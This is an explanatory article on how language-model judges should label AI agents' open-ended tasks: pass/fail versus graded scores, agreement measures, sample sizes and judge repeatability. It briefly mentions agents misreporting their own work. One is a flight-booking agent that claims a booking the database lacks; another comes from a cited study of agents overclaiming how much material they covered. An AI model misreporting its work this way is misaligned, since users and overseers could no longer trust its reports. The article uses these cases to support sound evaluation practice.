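# Pass/Fail or Graded Scores? How Language-Model Judges Should Label Open-Ended Agent Tasks

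## Background: a language model marking an agent's work

A language-model judge is a language model that reads a task and another system's work on it, then gives the work a label or a score. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers use judges to evaluate AI agents, which are language models that use tools to do things like search the web, edit files and send messages. Much of what people ask of agents is open-ended, meaning that many different results could satisfy the request. The judge can mark such work as pass or fail, or give it a score with several levels. This choice affects the success rates that developers publish and, where they train agents on the judge's verdicts, the behaviour they reward.

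Suppose a user asks an agent to find three refundable hotels under $150 near a venue, list them in a spreadsheet and email it. The agent meets every requirement except that one of the three hotels is not refundable.

### What the judge reads, and why a script is not enough

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineering teams, distinguishes two things a grader can look at, the transcript and the outcome. The transcript, or trajectory, is the full record of the run, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' results. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent can say in the transcript that it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

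The judge's prompt contains the task, the final output or the trajectory, and usually a rubric, which is the written standard to apply. Some prompts add a reference answer, an example of correct work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: a score from 1 to 10 for one response, a choice between two responses, and a score relative to a reference answer. The choice between pass/fail and graded scores arises only when the judge marks one run at a time, because a judge comparing two runs just picks the better one. A few judges also get tools. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let judges search the web and inspect the environment the agent had left behind, and these judges did better on average than judges that could only read.

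Often no judge is necessary. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives examples of end states that a program can check: the contents of a customer-service database, the attributes of a purchased item, a test suite that passes. Anthropic recommends such checks wherever they fit. In the hotel task, a script can confirm that the spreadsheet exists and that the email was sent. The choice of hotels is harder to check. Many sets of three might satisfy the request, prices change, and each hotel words its cancellation terms differently, so nobody can write the correct list in advance. *ALRM* (2026), an evaluation of robot control, has a simpler case of the same problem. A robot told to move all objects to the basket may take them in any order, so a comparison with one stored sequence would reject most of the correct ones.

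*MCPEval* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how far a fixed comparison can mislead. It compared each model's tool calls with GPT-4.1's on the same tasks, and separately had a judge score the work. OpenAI's o3 came sixth of ten models on strict matching, with 65.2%, but first on the judge's task-completion score, with 94.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that o3 simply calls tools differently from GPT-4.1. An over-generous judge could also produce part of such a gap, which is one reason to check judges as carefully as scripts.

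### Four labels for the hotel run

Under a strict binary label, the run fails. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, use a prompt with such a label for customer-service agents. The model must answer TRUE or FALSE, and must count partial completion, wrong arguments and skipped confirmations as failures. Failing the run seems right here, because a traveller who asks for refundable rooms presumably has a reason, and may discover the mistake only when trying to cancel.

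A graded score from 1 to 5 gives a milder result. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives its judge a rubric in which a 4 means "mostly correct with minor omissions or small inaccuracies", which describes the hotel run rather well. But a strict reader could give the run a 3, which covers work with about half the results correct and "some requirement not met".

The judge can also answer yes or no for each requirement separately. The request contains about five: three hotels near the venue, all under $150, all refundable, a spreadsheet, and an email. The run meets four. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes the usual set-up. In it, the judge receives the request, the response and one criterion at a time, and returns true or false. The overall score is a weighted sum of these answers.

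Lastly, the judge can return a probability of success. Bouchard and Chauhan get one from the same model that ran the agent, either by reading the probability it assigns to the word TRUE or by asking it for a yes-or-no guess and the chance that the guess is right. A "no" with 0.9 confidence becomes a success probability of 0.1. This number measures confidence in a yes-or-no answer, so although it looks like a finely graded score, 0.1 does not mean that the work is 10% good. A model that found the hotel's refund terms hard to read might return 0.5 for the same run.

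People who agree on every fact about the run can therefore fairly describe it as a fail, a 4 out of 5, or four requirements met out of five. They differ over whether one unmet requirement means the whole task failed. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same pass/fail verdict, and by that test the hotel request needs another sentence saying what happens if one hotel is wrong. In the same guide, it also recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. For example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

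### How three evaluations label their runs

LiveMCP-101 calculates both a pass/fail rate and a graded average from a single mark. Its 101 tasks require an agent to combine several online tools. One hard task, similar to the hotel search, is to find Airbnb listings at $150 to $160 a night within a 12-minute walk of a basketball arena and write a report on them. Because live prices change, a reference agent follows a checked plan at the same time as the agent under test. The judge compares the two results and gives a mark $s$ from 1 to 5, which Yin and colleagues rescale to $(s-1)/4$, so that a 1 becomes 0 and a 5 becomes 1. The task success rate is the share of tasks marked 5, and the average result score is the mean of the rescaled marks. If the judge gave the hotel run a 4, the run would count as 0 in the success rate and 0.75 in the average.

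GPT-5, the best of the 18 models, had a success rate of 58.42% and an average result score of 73.02%. These figures imply that its rescaled marks averaged about 0.35, equivalent to 2.4 out of 5, on the 42 tasks it did not fully solve. A typical failure therefore contained some correct work but was much worse than the hotel run. The two measures rank the models in broadly the same order, but Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking fully solved three more tasks than o4-mini and had a lower average score, 60.40% against 61.63%.

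*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) starts from yes-or-no answers instead. Its agents work on a simulated desktop computer containing one fictional person's emails, bookings and bank records, and each of the 184 tasks has 3 to 13 criteria. For every criterion, the judge reads the task, the agent's whole action history and all the screenshots, then returns success or failure. The perfect rate is the share of tasks on which every criterion passed, while the rubric score adds up the weights of the criteria that passed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect rate of 55.4% and a rubric score of 81.8%. For Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, they were 7.6% and 42.5%. Qwen met a fair share of the tasks' requirements, but a reader who saw only its perfect rate would think it nearly useless on them.

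AJ-Bench tests judges on 516 agent trajectories, each labelled only as a success or a failure. The labels come from people, from checked scripts or, for 27 of the web-search trajectories, from a majority vote of six language models. In the file and database tasks, a trajectory succeeds only if it satisfies every explicit requirement. The hotel run would fail by that rule, and its label would not show the four requirements it met.

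### Four questions about a label

Arguments about pass/fail and graded scores often run together four questions that have separate answers.

One consideration is how much information the label gives. Under pass/fail, the hotel run gets the same label as a run that crashed on its first search, while a graded scale can separate them with a 4 and a 1. Having only two levels also puts developers at a statistical disadvantage when they compare agents. Another consideration is repeatability, which is whether the same judge gives the same run the same label again under the same prompt. Language models usually sample their output, so a run that gets a 4 today can get a 3 tomorrow. Reproducibility is stricter, because it requires the label to remain consistent under a different judge, prompt wording or scale. It also matters whether the label matches what an expert would say.

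A judge that passes every run in which an email went out, and checks nothing else, would give the same labels each time, as would any other judge using that rule. They would always pass the hotel run, even though an expert who treats "refundable" as a requirement would always fail it. Repeating the judging would never reveal this disagreement.

Evidence on one of these questions can also be mistaken for evidence on another. Yin and colleagues had three judges mark the same models, and GPT-5's success rate came out at 58.42%, 57.43% and 58.42%. These totals agree closely, but two judges can pass the same number of tasks without passing the same ones, so claims about individual labels need a measure that compares judges run by run.

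### Measures of agreement

The right measure depends on the kind of label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends plain kappa or alpha for unordered categories, weighted versions for ordered levels, and correlation, the intraclass correlation or average error for continuous numbers. Pass/fail labels count as unordered categories because, with only two values, all disagreements are the same size. Marks from 1 to 5 are ordered, though researchers often treat them as continuous numbers.

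**Raw agreement** is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose an expert passes eight of ten runs and fails the other two. A careful judge passes the same eight plus one of the two bad runs, for a raw agreement of 0.9. The email judge passes all ten and still reaches 0.8. For graded scores, *M-GATE* (2026) reports both exact agreement and within-one agreement, which also accepts marks one point apart, such as a 4 and a 5.

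**Cohen's kappa** removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. For the careful judge, $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so kappa is 0.16/0.26, or about 0.62. For the email judge, $p_e$ is 0.8, the same as its raw agreement, so kappa is 0.

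Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly all items deserve the same label. If an expert and the judge each mark one run in a hundred as failed, but not the same run, they agree on 98 runs and kappa is slightly below zero. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected measures.

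**Weighted kappa** is the version of kappa for ordered levels. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) argues for it on the grounds that a 4 against a 5 is much closer to agreement than a 1 against a 5. The penalty for each disagreement grows with the distance between the marks, and the common quadratic weighting squares that distance. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. Suppose an expert gives four runs 5, 4, 2 and 1, and a judge gives them 4, 5, 1 and 2. The marks never match, so plain kappa is −0.33. The average squared distance is 1, compared with 5 expected by chance, so quadratic weighted kappa is 0.80. With only two levels, weighted and plain kappa are identical.

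The same four runs show why a weighted kappa on graded scores and a plain kappa on pass/fail labels are not comparable. If only a 5 counts as a pass, as in LiveMCP-101's success rate, the expert and the judge pass different runs and kappa is −0.33. If a 4 also passes, they agree on every run and kappa is 1. LiveMCP-101 reports quadratic weighted kappas above 0.85 between its judge and human experts on final results, from a sample of 30 tasks. Those values indicate strong agreement on the 1-to-5 scores, but they do not by themselves show how often the judge and the experts agree that a run earned a 5.

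**Krippendorff's alpha** extends the idea to any number of raters and tolerates missing labels. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the formula:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed within items, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the items at random. For example, suppose three judges label three runs. All three pass the first run and fail the second. On the third, one judge passes the run, one fails it and one returns no label. Two of the eight labels disagree with another label on the same run, so $D_o$ is 0.25. Two labels drawn at random from the four passes and four fails would differ with probability 4/7, so $D_e$ is 4/7 and alpha is about 0.56.

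Alpha suits both binary and ordered labels because the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between them. *Rating Roulette* (2025) treats all disagreements alike for binary labels and uses an ordered distance for ordered ones. It applies alpha to one judge's repeated ratings as well as to different judges. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a student-advice chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for correctness and were unanimous on only 55.8% of them. Ordered alpha was 0.687. Fleiss' kappa, a multi-rater measure that ignores order, was lower because many of the disagreements were between a 1 and a 2.

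**The intraclass correlation (ICC)** is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in the work rather than from who marked it or on which pass. If a judge scores three runs 5, 3 and 1, then 4, 3 and 2 on a second pass, the variance due to the runs is 2 and the leftover variance is 0.5, so the ICC is 2/2.5, or 0.8. The ICC suits numeric scores, including 1-to-5 marks treated as numbers, and *MIRAGE* (2025) uses it to check one model's scores across three passes. Some forms of the ICC ignore a constant offset between judges. If one judge gives three runs 4, 3 and 2 and another gives them 5, 4 and 3, the ICC is 1 on the "consistency" form and 0.67 on the "absolute agreement" form. The offset matters if the pass mark is 4, because the first judge passes one run and the second passes two.

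**Macro-F1** treats one set of labels, normally the expert's, as correct. For each label, precision is the share of times the judge used it correctly, recall is the share of items deserving the label that the judge gave it to, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On the ten runs above, the careful judge has an F1 of 0.94 for passes and 0.67 for fails, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.80. The email judge has 0.89 for passes and 0 for fails, which gives 0.44. The two judges would look nearly equal on F1 for passes alone. Macro-F1 works for pass/fail labels and for unordered failure categories. On a 1-to-5 scale, it treats giving a 4 instead of a 5 as just as wrong as giving a 1.

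## What a pass or fail label leaves out

The usual argument for graded scores is that agents' work has more than two levels of quality, so a pass/fail label gives the same value to unequal pieces of work. An evaluation that uses pass/fail labels would therefore need more runs to show that one agent is better than another.

Failed runs on open-ended tasks can be partly right, as GPT-5's typically were on LiveMCP-101, and passing runs also vary in quality. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-ran some tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and recorded quantities that its tests normally compare with a threshold and then discard. Three models passed one task every time, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for each of the other two.

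A pass or fail label also distorts the differences between runs. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) imagine four people, A to D, in order along a scale, with B just below the median and C just above it. A split at the median treats A and B as equal and B and C as different, even though B is much closer to C than to A. In the hotel task, a run that lists one hotel at $151 fails, as does a run that crashed, but a run that lists the same hotel at $149 passes.

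### Bits per label

Information theory gives an upper limit on what a label can convey. If a judge uses level $i$ for a share $p_i$ of runs, the average information in a label, in bits, is at most

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A pass/fail label carries 1 bit of information when half the runs pass, but only 0.29 bits on a hard task where 5% pass, because nearly every label is a fail. A five-level score can carry up to 2.32 bits, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.66.

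Real judges fall far short of that last figure. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 chatbot responses in several formats. On the 0-to-100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 different values, mostly multiples of five. Because they used some values more often than others, the scale carried only as much information as 9 to 12 equally used levels, or 3.2 to 3.6 bits. The 1-to-5 scale carried as much as 3.3 to 4.4 levels, or about 2 bits. Going from two levels to five therefore added roughly as much information as going from five to 101.

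Pass/fail labels often don't identify the best of several outputs. With these labels, outputs tied for the top score on 77–78% of the prompts, so a random draw decided the winner. Ties at the top fell to 60–66% with scores from 1 to 5 and 40–47% with scores from 0 to 100. Ties can be much more common than that, even on a long scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used about 20 distinct values between 0 and 100, and 67% of pairs of responses tied. One cause is that scores can bunch near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found this in the 12 judges it tested, which scored rejected responses only slightly below preferred ones.

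*TrustJudge* (2025) proves that a graded mark can also hide differences in the judge's assessment. Suppose a judge assigns a probability to each mark and reports only the most likely one. It gives one run a 90% chance of deserving a 4 and a 10% chance of deserving a 5. It gives another a 50% chance of a 4, 30% of a 3 and 20% of a 2. Both runs get a 4, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.1 and 3.3.

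Bits measure how much the labels vary, and some of that variation may have nothing to do with the quality of the work. A judge that picked marks from 1 to 5 at random would produce the full 2.32 bits per label, but its labels would be useless to the developer. Extra levels also don't always lead to better results. When Gondara and colleagues trained models on responses selected using each format, the models trained on pass/fail selections did slightly worse than those trained on 1-to-5 selections in all 12 comparisons, but the differences were too small to be conclusive.

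### How many runs it takes to compare two agents

The cost of using two levels is a classical result in statistics. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, considered two normally distributed variables with some correlation between them. Splitting one of them into high and low multiplies the share of variance it explains in the other by

$$e^2 = \frac{h^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of cases on one side of the cut and $h$ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. For a split at the mean, which is also the median, this is 0.399²/0.25, or about 0.64. The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle. One standard deviation out, 0.44 remains, and at 1.5 standard deviations only 0.27. In one of Cohen's examples, a study that needs 84 cases with the original scores needs 133 after a median split.

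The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose the quality of each agent's runs follows a normal distribution with the same spread, and the better agent's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a test at the 5% level, meaning one that reports a difference only 5% of the time when there is none. If the judge could score quality exactly, the number of runs needed for each agent would be

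$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.3^2} \approx 174$$

For pass/fail labels, the formula uses the two pass rates:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

If the pass mark is at the weaker agent's median, that agent passes 50% of its runs and the better one passes 61.8%. The developer then needs about 274 runs of each agent (174 divided by 0.64). If the task is so hard that the weaker agent passes only 5%, the better one passes 8.9% and the developer needs about 654. A task easy enough for the weaker agent to pass 95% of its runs requires even more, about 980.

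A scale with a few levels keeps most of what a pass or fail label loses. If marks from 1 to 5 split the weaker agent's runs into equal fifths, about 196 runs are enough, 22 more than with an exact score. Few rubrics will split runs so evenly, but the result suggests that developers gain little from a 100-point scale when comparing averages.

Researchers could make up for a coarse label by collecting more data, but medical researchers, who also choose between coarse and fine measures, do not seem to collect enough. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), a blog post, describes a study of 21,435 randomized trials, about two-thirds of which had a binary outcome. The trials with binary outcomes had larger samples on average, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results.

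More runs do not settle every question about agents, because an agent's results depend on its scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work) as well as on the model. When a benchmark's main problem is that it has tried few scaffolds, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Finer labels reduce the same kind of error as extra tasks do, so they probably have the same limit.

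### When the judge makes mistakes

All of these figures assume a judge that never errs. MacCallum and colleagues say that discarding information is justified only if the information is mostly error or some other benefit makes up for the loss. The error argument is serious for language-model judges, which often mark the same response differently when sampled repeatedly.

If the scores have a reliability of 0.5, half of their variance across an agent's runs comes from the work and half is random noise from the judge. The noise doubles the variance, so the developer needs about 349 runs per agent. If another judge gives pass/fail labels at the median and is right 95% of the time on both good and bad runs, its errors shrink the gap between the two pass rates by a tenth, from 11.8 to 10.6 percentage points. The developer then needs about 341 runs per agent, so grading no longer has an advantage.

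However, this comparison assumes that the pass/fail question is much easier to judge. If a developer splits the noisy scores at the median instead, the labels are right only 75% of the time and the number of runs rises to about 548. Cohen makes the general point that random error weakens a correlation, and splitting the scores then weakens it again by the same factor as before.

| What the judge returns | Runs needed per agent |
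|---|---|
| Exact score | 174 |
| Marks from 1 to 5, equal fifths | 196 |
| Pass/fail at the weaker agent's median | 274 |
| Pass/fail, weaker agent passes 5% | 654 |
| Pass/fail, weaker agent passes 95% | 980 |
| Score with reliability 0.5 | 349 |
| Pass/fail at the median, 95% accurate | 341 |
| Reliability-0.5 score cut at the median | 548 |

Whether grading helps therefore depends on how noisy the grades are and whether the judge is more accurate with only two options. A score with a reliability above about 0.64 is better than even a flawless pass/fail label with its cutoff at the median. Below that, a good enough binary judge can be better. A judge may well answer "Are all three hotels refundable?" more consistently than "How good is this list, from 1 to 5?"

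The calculation treats noise as random. A judge that prefers one agent's writing style would favour that agent under both pass/fail labels and graded scores, and more runs would not correct this bias.

### Scoring the same runs three ways

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of coarse labels on real agents. Their main comparison uses published runs from five benchmarks that record a continuous quantity for each run, such as a contest score or the speed of a program. They scored the same runs in three ways. The pass/fail label records whether a run reached a reference, such as the median human contestant. The capped score gives partial credit up to the reference and nothing beyond it. The uncapped score also rewards runs for beating the reference, up to a generous limit:

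$$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

$J$ is the measured quantity. Its baseline value scores 0, and its reference value scores 1. If the baseline is 1,000 points and the reference is 2,000, a run with 4,000 points scores 2 without a cap and 1 with one. Invalid runs score 0.

Dong and colleagues compared the three by sorting the top ten agents on each benchmark into tiers. An agent starts a new tier if it is significantly worse than the leader of the current one, so more tiers mean a finer ranking.

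| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, capped | Tiers, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software projects) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

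ALE-Bench shows most clearly what a pass/fail label leaves out. Its official continuous score separates the top ten models into three tiers. Under pass/fail, five models pass 39 of the 40 problems and all ten fall into one tier. The uncapped score restores the three tiers.

Partial credit below the median human didn't help with this ranking, because the best models had nearly always reached that level. A score capped there gives them full marks on almost every problem, just as pass/fail does. These models differ in how far they exceed the median human, and Dong and colleagues recovered all three tiers by keeping pass/fail below that level and giving credit only for the margin above it.

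A judge's rubric can have the same defect. If a 5 means the work meets every requirement, two agents that always find three suitable hotels will tie, even if one finds much better hotels. The 4 for the run with one non-refundable hotel is useful for comparing agents that often make such mistakes. To compare agents that rarely do, the rubric needs a level above "all requirements met".

On ALE-Bench, raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score split the top ten newer models into two tiers, but it gave 89% of the older models zero on every problem. Using six pass marks per problem, which creates a seven-level graded scale, split the newer top ten into three tiers and the older top ten into two. This scale did about as well as the continuous score, and it is the closest the study comes to the kind of scale that judges use.

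Graded scores helped less on the other benchmarks. Few runs on METR's tasks beat the reference, and partial credit left the number of tiers unchanged. On MLE-bench, pass/fail already separated the leaders well, and a few extreme contest results made the graded averages noisier. On SWE-fficiency, partial credit below the reference added one tier. The benchmark's official score is also continuous, but it put all seven models in one tier because it uses a type of average that a few failed tasks can dominate. A graded score can therefore rank agents worse than pass/fail does if the scores are averaged poorly.

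Programs measured all of these quantities, with no grading by language models. Dong and colleagues leave out deliverables such as reports, which have no single quantity to measure. The study shows how much a ranking could gain from accurate grades, but a language-model judge's grades would contain errors.

### Partial credit from milestones

A robotics test is closer to a judge's rubric because its grades come from yes-or-no questions about progress. Its runs come from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a Toyota Research Institute study that compared robot-control models on long tasks such as slicing an apple or setting a breakfast table. Each task had a list of milestones, and a run's score was the share it reached. A program checked the milestones in simulation, while people answered the questions as they watched the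 real robots.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) used these runs in *Beyond Binary Success* to work out how many a researcher would need to decide that one model was better. Their tests check the results after each run and stop once the evidence is strong enough. In simulation, comparing two models on five tasks took a total of 598 runs with partial credit on six to eight levels, and 1,280 with the best pass/fail test. On real robots, the totals were 286 and 376. If a test couldn't decide which model was better on a task, the totals include the maximum number of runs for that task.

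These totals compare different statistical tests as well as different labels, but one test in the study worked with both kinds of label. In simulation, it needed 604 runs with partial credit and 1,510 with pass/fail. On real robots, it needed 260 with partial credit and 426 with pass/fail. So most of the reduction in runs came from the labels.

With pass/fail, three of the five real-robot comparisons were undecided after 50 runs per model, while partial credit left one undecided. Apple slicing shows why partial credit helped. Pass/fail could not separate the models on this task, but partial credit did after 29 runs each. The TRI LBM Team had noticed that the stronger model always completed part of the task, while the weaker one sometimes completed none of it.

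When other people rechecked about 27% of the real-robot runs, they disagreed with 2.31% of the human evaluators' success labels and 6.25% of their answers to the detailed questions. Partial credit still reduced the number of runs needed, despite the higher error rate in the detailed answers. A language model reading an agent's trajectory might make more mistakes than a person watching a robot arm, so the reduction might be smaller with a language-model judge.

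Partial credit also measures how far a model gets on average, which is slightly different from how often it finishes. One model can get further than another without finishing more often. Some of the speed comes from measuring progress instead of success, because progress is easier to measure.

### A benchmark where most work fails

Experts can grade office work in a similar way. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three agents on 70 management-consulting tasks. Each response was scored on about 15 yes-or-no checks, and a human expert marked it from 0 to 3 on five criteria. To be accepted, a response had to pass at least 80% of the checks and average at least 2.5 on the criteria, with no zeros.

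No agent produced an acceptable response on 45 of the 70 tasks. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had 15.7% of its responses accepted, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had 12.9%. Seventy tasks are too few to distinguish these rates, as expected from the calculation for very hard tasks.

Asthana and colleagues also calculated a score from 0 to 100, half from the checks and half from the criteria. On this score, o3 averaged 61.4, Gemini 52.6 and Claude 38.5. Only the 22.9-point gap between o3 and Claude was statistically significant.

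The score includes a pass/fail rule that gives zero overall to any response with a zero on one criterion, so this result is a less clear win for grading than it looks. The rule applied to 41.4% of Claude's responses and 10% of o3's. Without it, o3 averages 61.5 and Claude 50.2, and the gap between them is about half as large.

A binary label based on that rule alone would also have easily separated the two agents, since the gap between 29 failures and 7 on 70 tasks is far larger than chance would produce. Much of the problem with the acceptance label was therefore that its standard was so high that nearly everything failed. Developers who need a binary label can recover some of the lost information by setting the pass mark where agents succeed about half the time, as long as a pass at that level is still meaningful to users.

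### The decision may be binary

A reasonable objection is that the label should perhaps be pass or fail because the decision that follows is yes or no, such as whether a traveller books from the list or whether a company releases an agent.

Doctors have used the same argument for "responder analysis", in which researchers divide a trial's patients into those who improved enough to matter and those who did not. Snapinn and Jiang, two statisticians at Amgen, object that this can greatly reduce statistical efficiency and fails to achieve its main goal of showing that a treatment's effect is large enough to be clinically relevant.

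A developer can turn an agent's grades into pass/fail labels later, as LiveMCP-101 does by counting only 5s as successes, but can't recover grades from pass/fail labels. Keeping the grades also lets people with different needs set different pass marks. A traveller who is certain to make the trip might accept a list with a non-refundable hotel that another traveller would reject. This works only if the grades distinguish the flaws that affect the decision. A rubric that gives a 4 both for a non-refundable hotel and for a misspelled hotel name would not help either traveller.

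The objection does hold when the developer wants to know how often an agent's work is usable. Suppose one agent scores 4 on every run, and another scores 5 on half its runs and 2 on the rest. The first has the higher average, 4 against 3.5, but a traveller who needs every requirement met could use none of its lists and half of the second agent's. Asthana and colleagues likewise consider the graded score more informative for research and the acceptance rate more relevant to whether an agent is ready for production. A developer choosing an agent for that traveller has to estimate the pass rate itself, even though this takes more runs.

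## Whether the same work gets the same label again

In the calculation above, a graded score with a reliability below about 0.64 could do worse than a good enough pass/fail label. Some of that unreliability appears when the same judge marks the same work twice, but more appears when a developer changes the judge, the prompt or the scale.

### Why a judge changes its label

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. If it assigns a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a 3, it returns a 3 on about 40% of runs. The temperature setting controls how random the draws are, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely token. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark student essays repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, then repeated part of the experiment at 0. Random sampling accounted for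 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the model.

The rest of the variation comes from how providers run their models. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o Mini score the same responses ten times for *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration. The scores varied even with a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) suggests that request batching and small rounding differences can cause this.

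Random variation changes a label only when the work is close to a boundary. Suppose a judge's unrounded scores for the hotel run average 3.6, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and are then rounded to whole marks. The run gets a 4 about 59% of the time and a 3 about 40% of the time, so two readings give the same mark only about half the time. If only a 5 passes, the run fails on 99% of readings, and two readings give the same verdict 98% of the time. But if a 4 also passes, the verdict changes between readings about as often as the mark does.

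A scale from 1 to 5 has four boundaries and a pass/fail label has one, so more runs will be near a boundary on the graded scale. A rubric that does not define the line between a 3 and a 4 makes this worse. However, a change from 4 to 3 is a smaller error than a change from pass to fail, and the share of identical labels does not reflect that difference.

### Repeated runs of the same judge

Pass/fail labels can also be very unstable when a model judges the same work again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models judge the same items three times each, at a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, where the judge decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B.

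Alpha was lower on MT-Bench, where the judge chose the better of two conversations or declared a tie. It was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 for the three models, and even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the items. On SummEval, the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The DeepSeek and Qwen3 judges repeated their scores fairly well for coherence and factual consistency but very poorly for fluency, so repeatability also depends on what the judge assesses.

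These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most newer measurements show better repeatability. The measurement closest to the hotel task is in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 runs in which an agent had not covered all the material it should have, deciding whether the agent's report admitted this, left it out or explicitly claimed otherwise. Over eight readings, 91.1% of the runs got the same label every time, and a single reading matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about whether a report counted as an "explicit overclaim".

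Other recent studies report the following:

- *ListQA* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to score lists of facts at a temperature of 0.7.
- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 at a temperature of 0 to score how well aligned a model's answers were.
- *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of answers, also at 0.
- *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a judge score eight attempts at transcribing each of 39 tables.

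| Judge | Label | Readings | Same label every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (*Rating Roulette*) | Better of two, or a tie | 3 | 61.3% |
| Table-transcription judge | Fine-grained score | 3 | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Better of two, or a tie | 10 | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Score for a list | 5 | 86–90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Three categories | 8 | 91.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Numeric score | 3 | 94% |

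The figures are not directly comparable, because eight identical labels are harder to achieve than three. Newer models also don't fully explain the differences, since older ones can be consistent too. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 judge models, including GPT-4o and the small Gemma 2 9B, agreed with themselves at least 95.5% of the time over five readings at a temperature of 0. Gemma was more consistent than GPT-4o. The figures also don't show that fewer levels always bring better repeatability, since Claude Haiku's numeric scores repeated more often than Gemini's three-way verdicts.

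Instability is usually concentrated in a few items. Gemini never changed its verdict on 40 of the 50 pairs, but on the other ten, two readings disagreed about a third of the time. Yagubyan had GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini compare pairs of good answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. The median was only 4% to 6%, but about a quarter of the pairs exceeded 20%. This is a hard test because Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality and changed their order between trials. Some of the reversals may be due to the order.

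Whether this instability matters depends on how the developer uses the labels. In *ListQA*, more than a tenth of individual scores changed at least once, but the average for each model moved by no more than 0.0017, because random errors largely cancel over 9,045 items. Choosing the best of several similar outputs is much less stable. The table-transcription judge gave the top score to the same attempt or attempts in all three readings for only 41% of the tables.

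### Stable labels can be wrong

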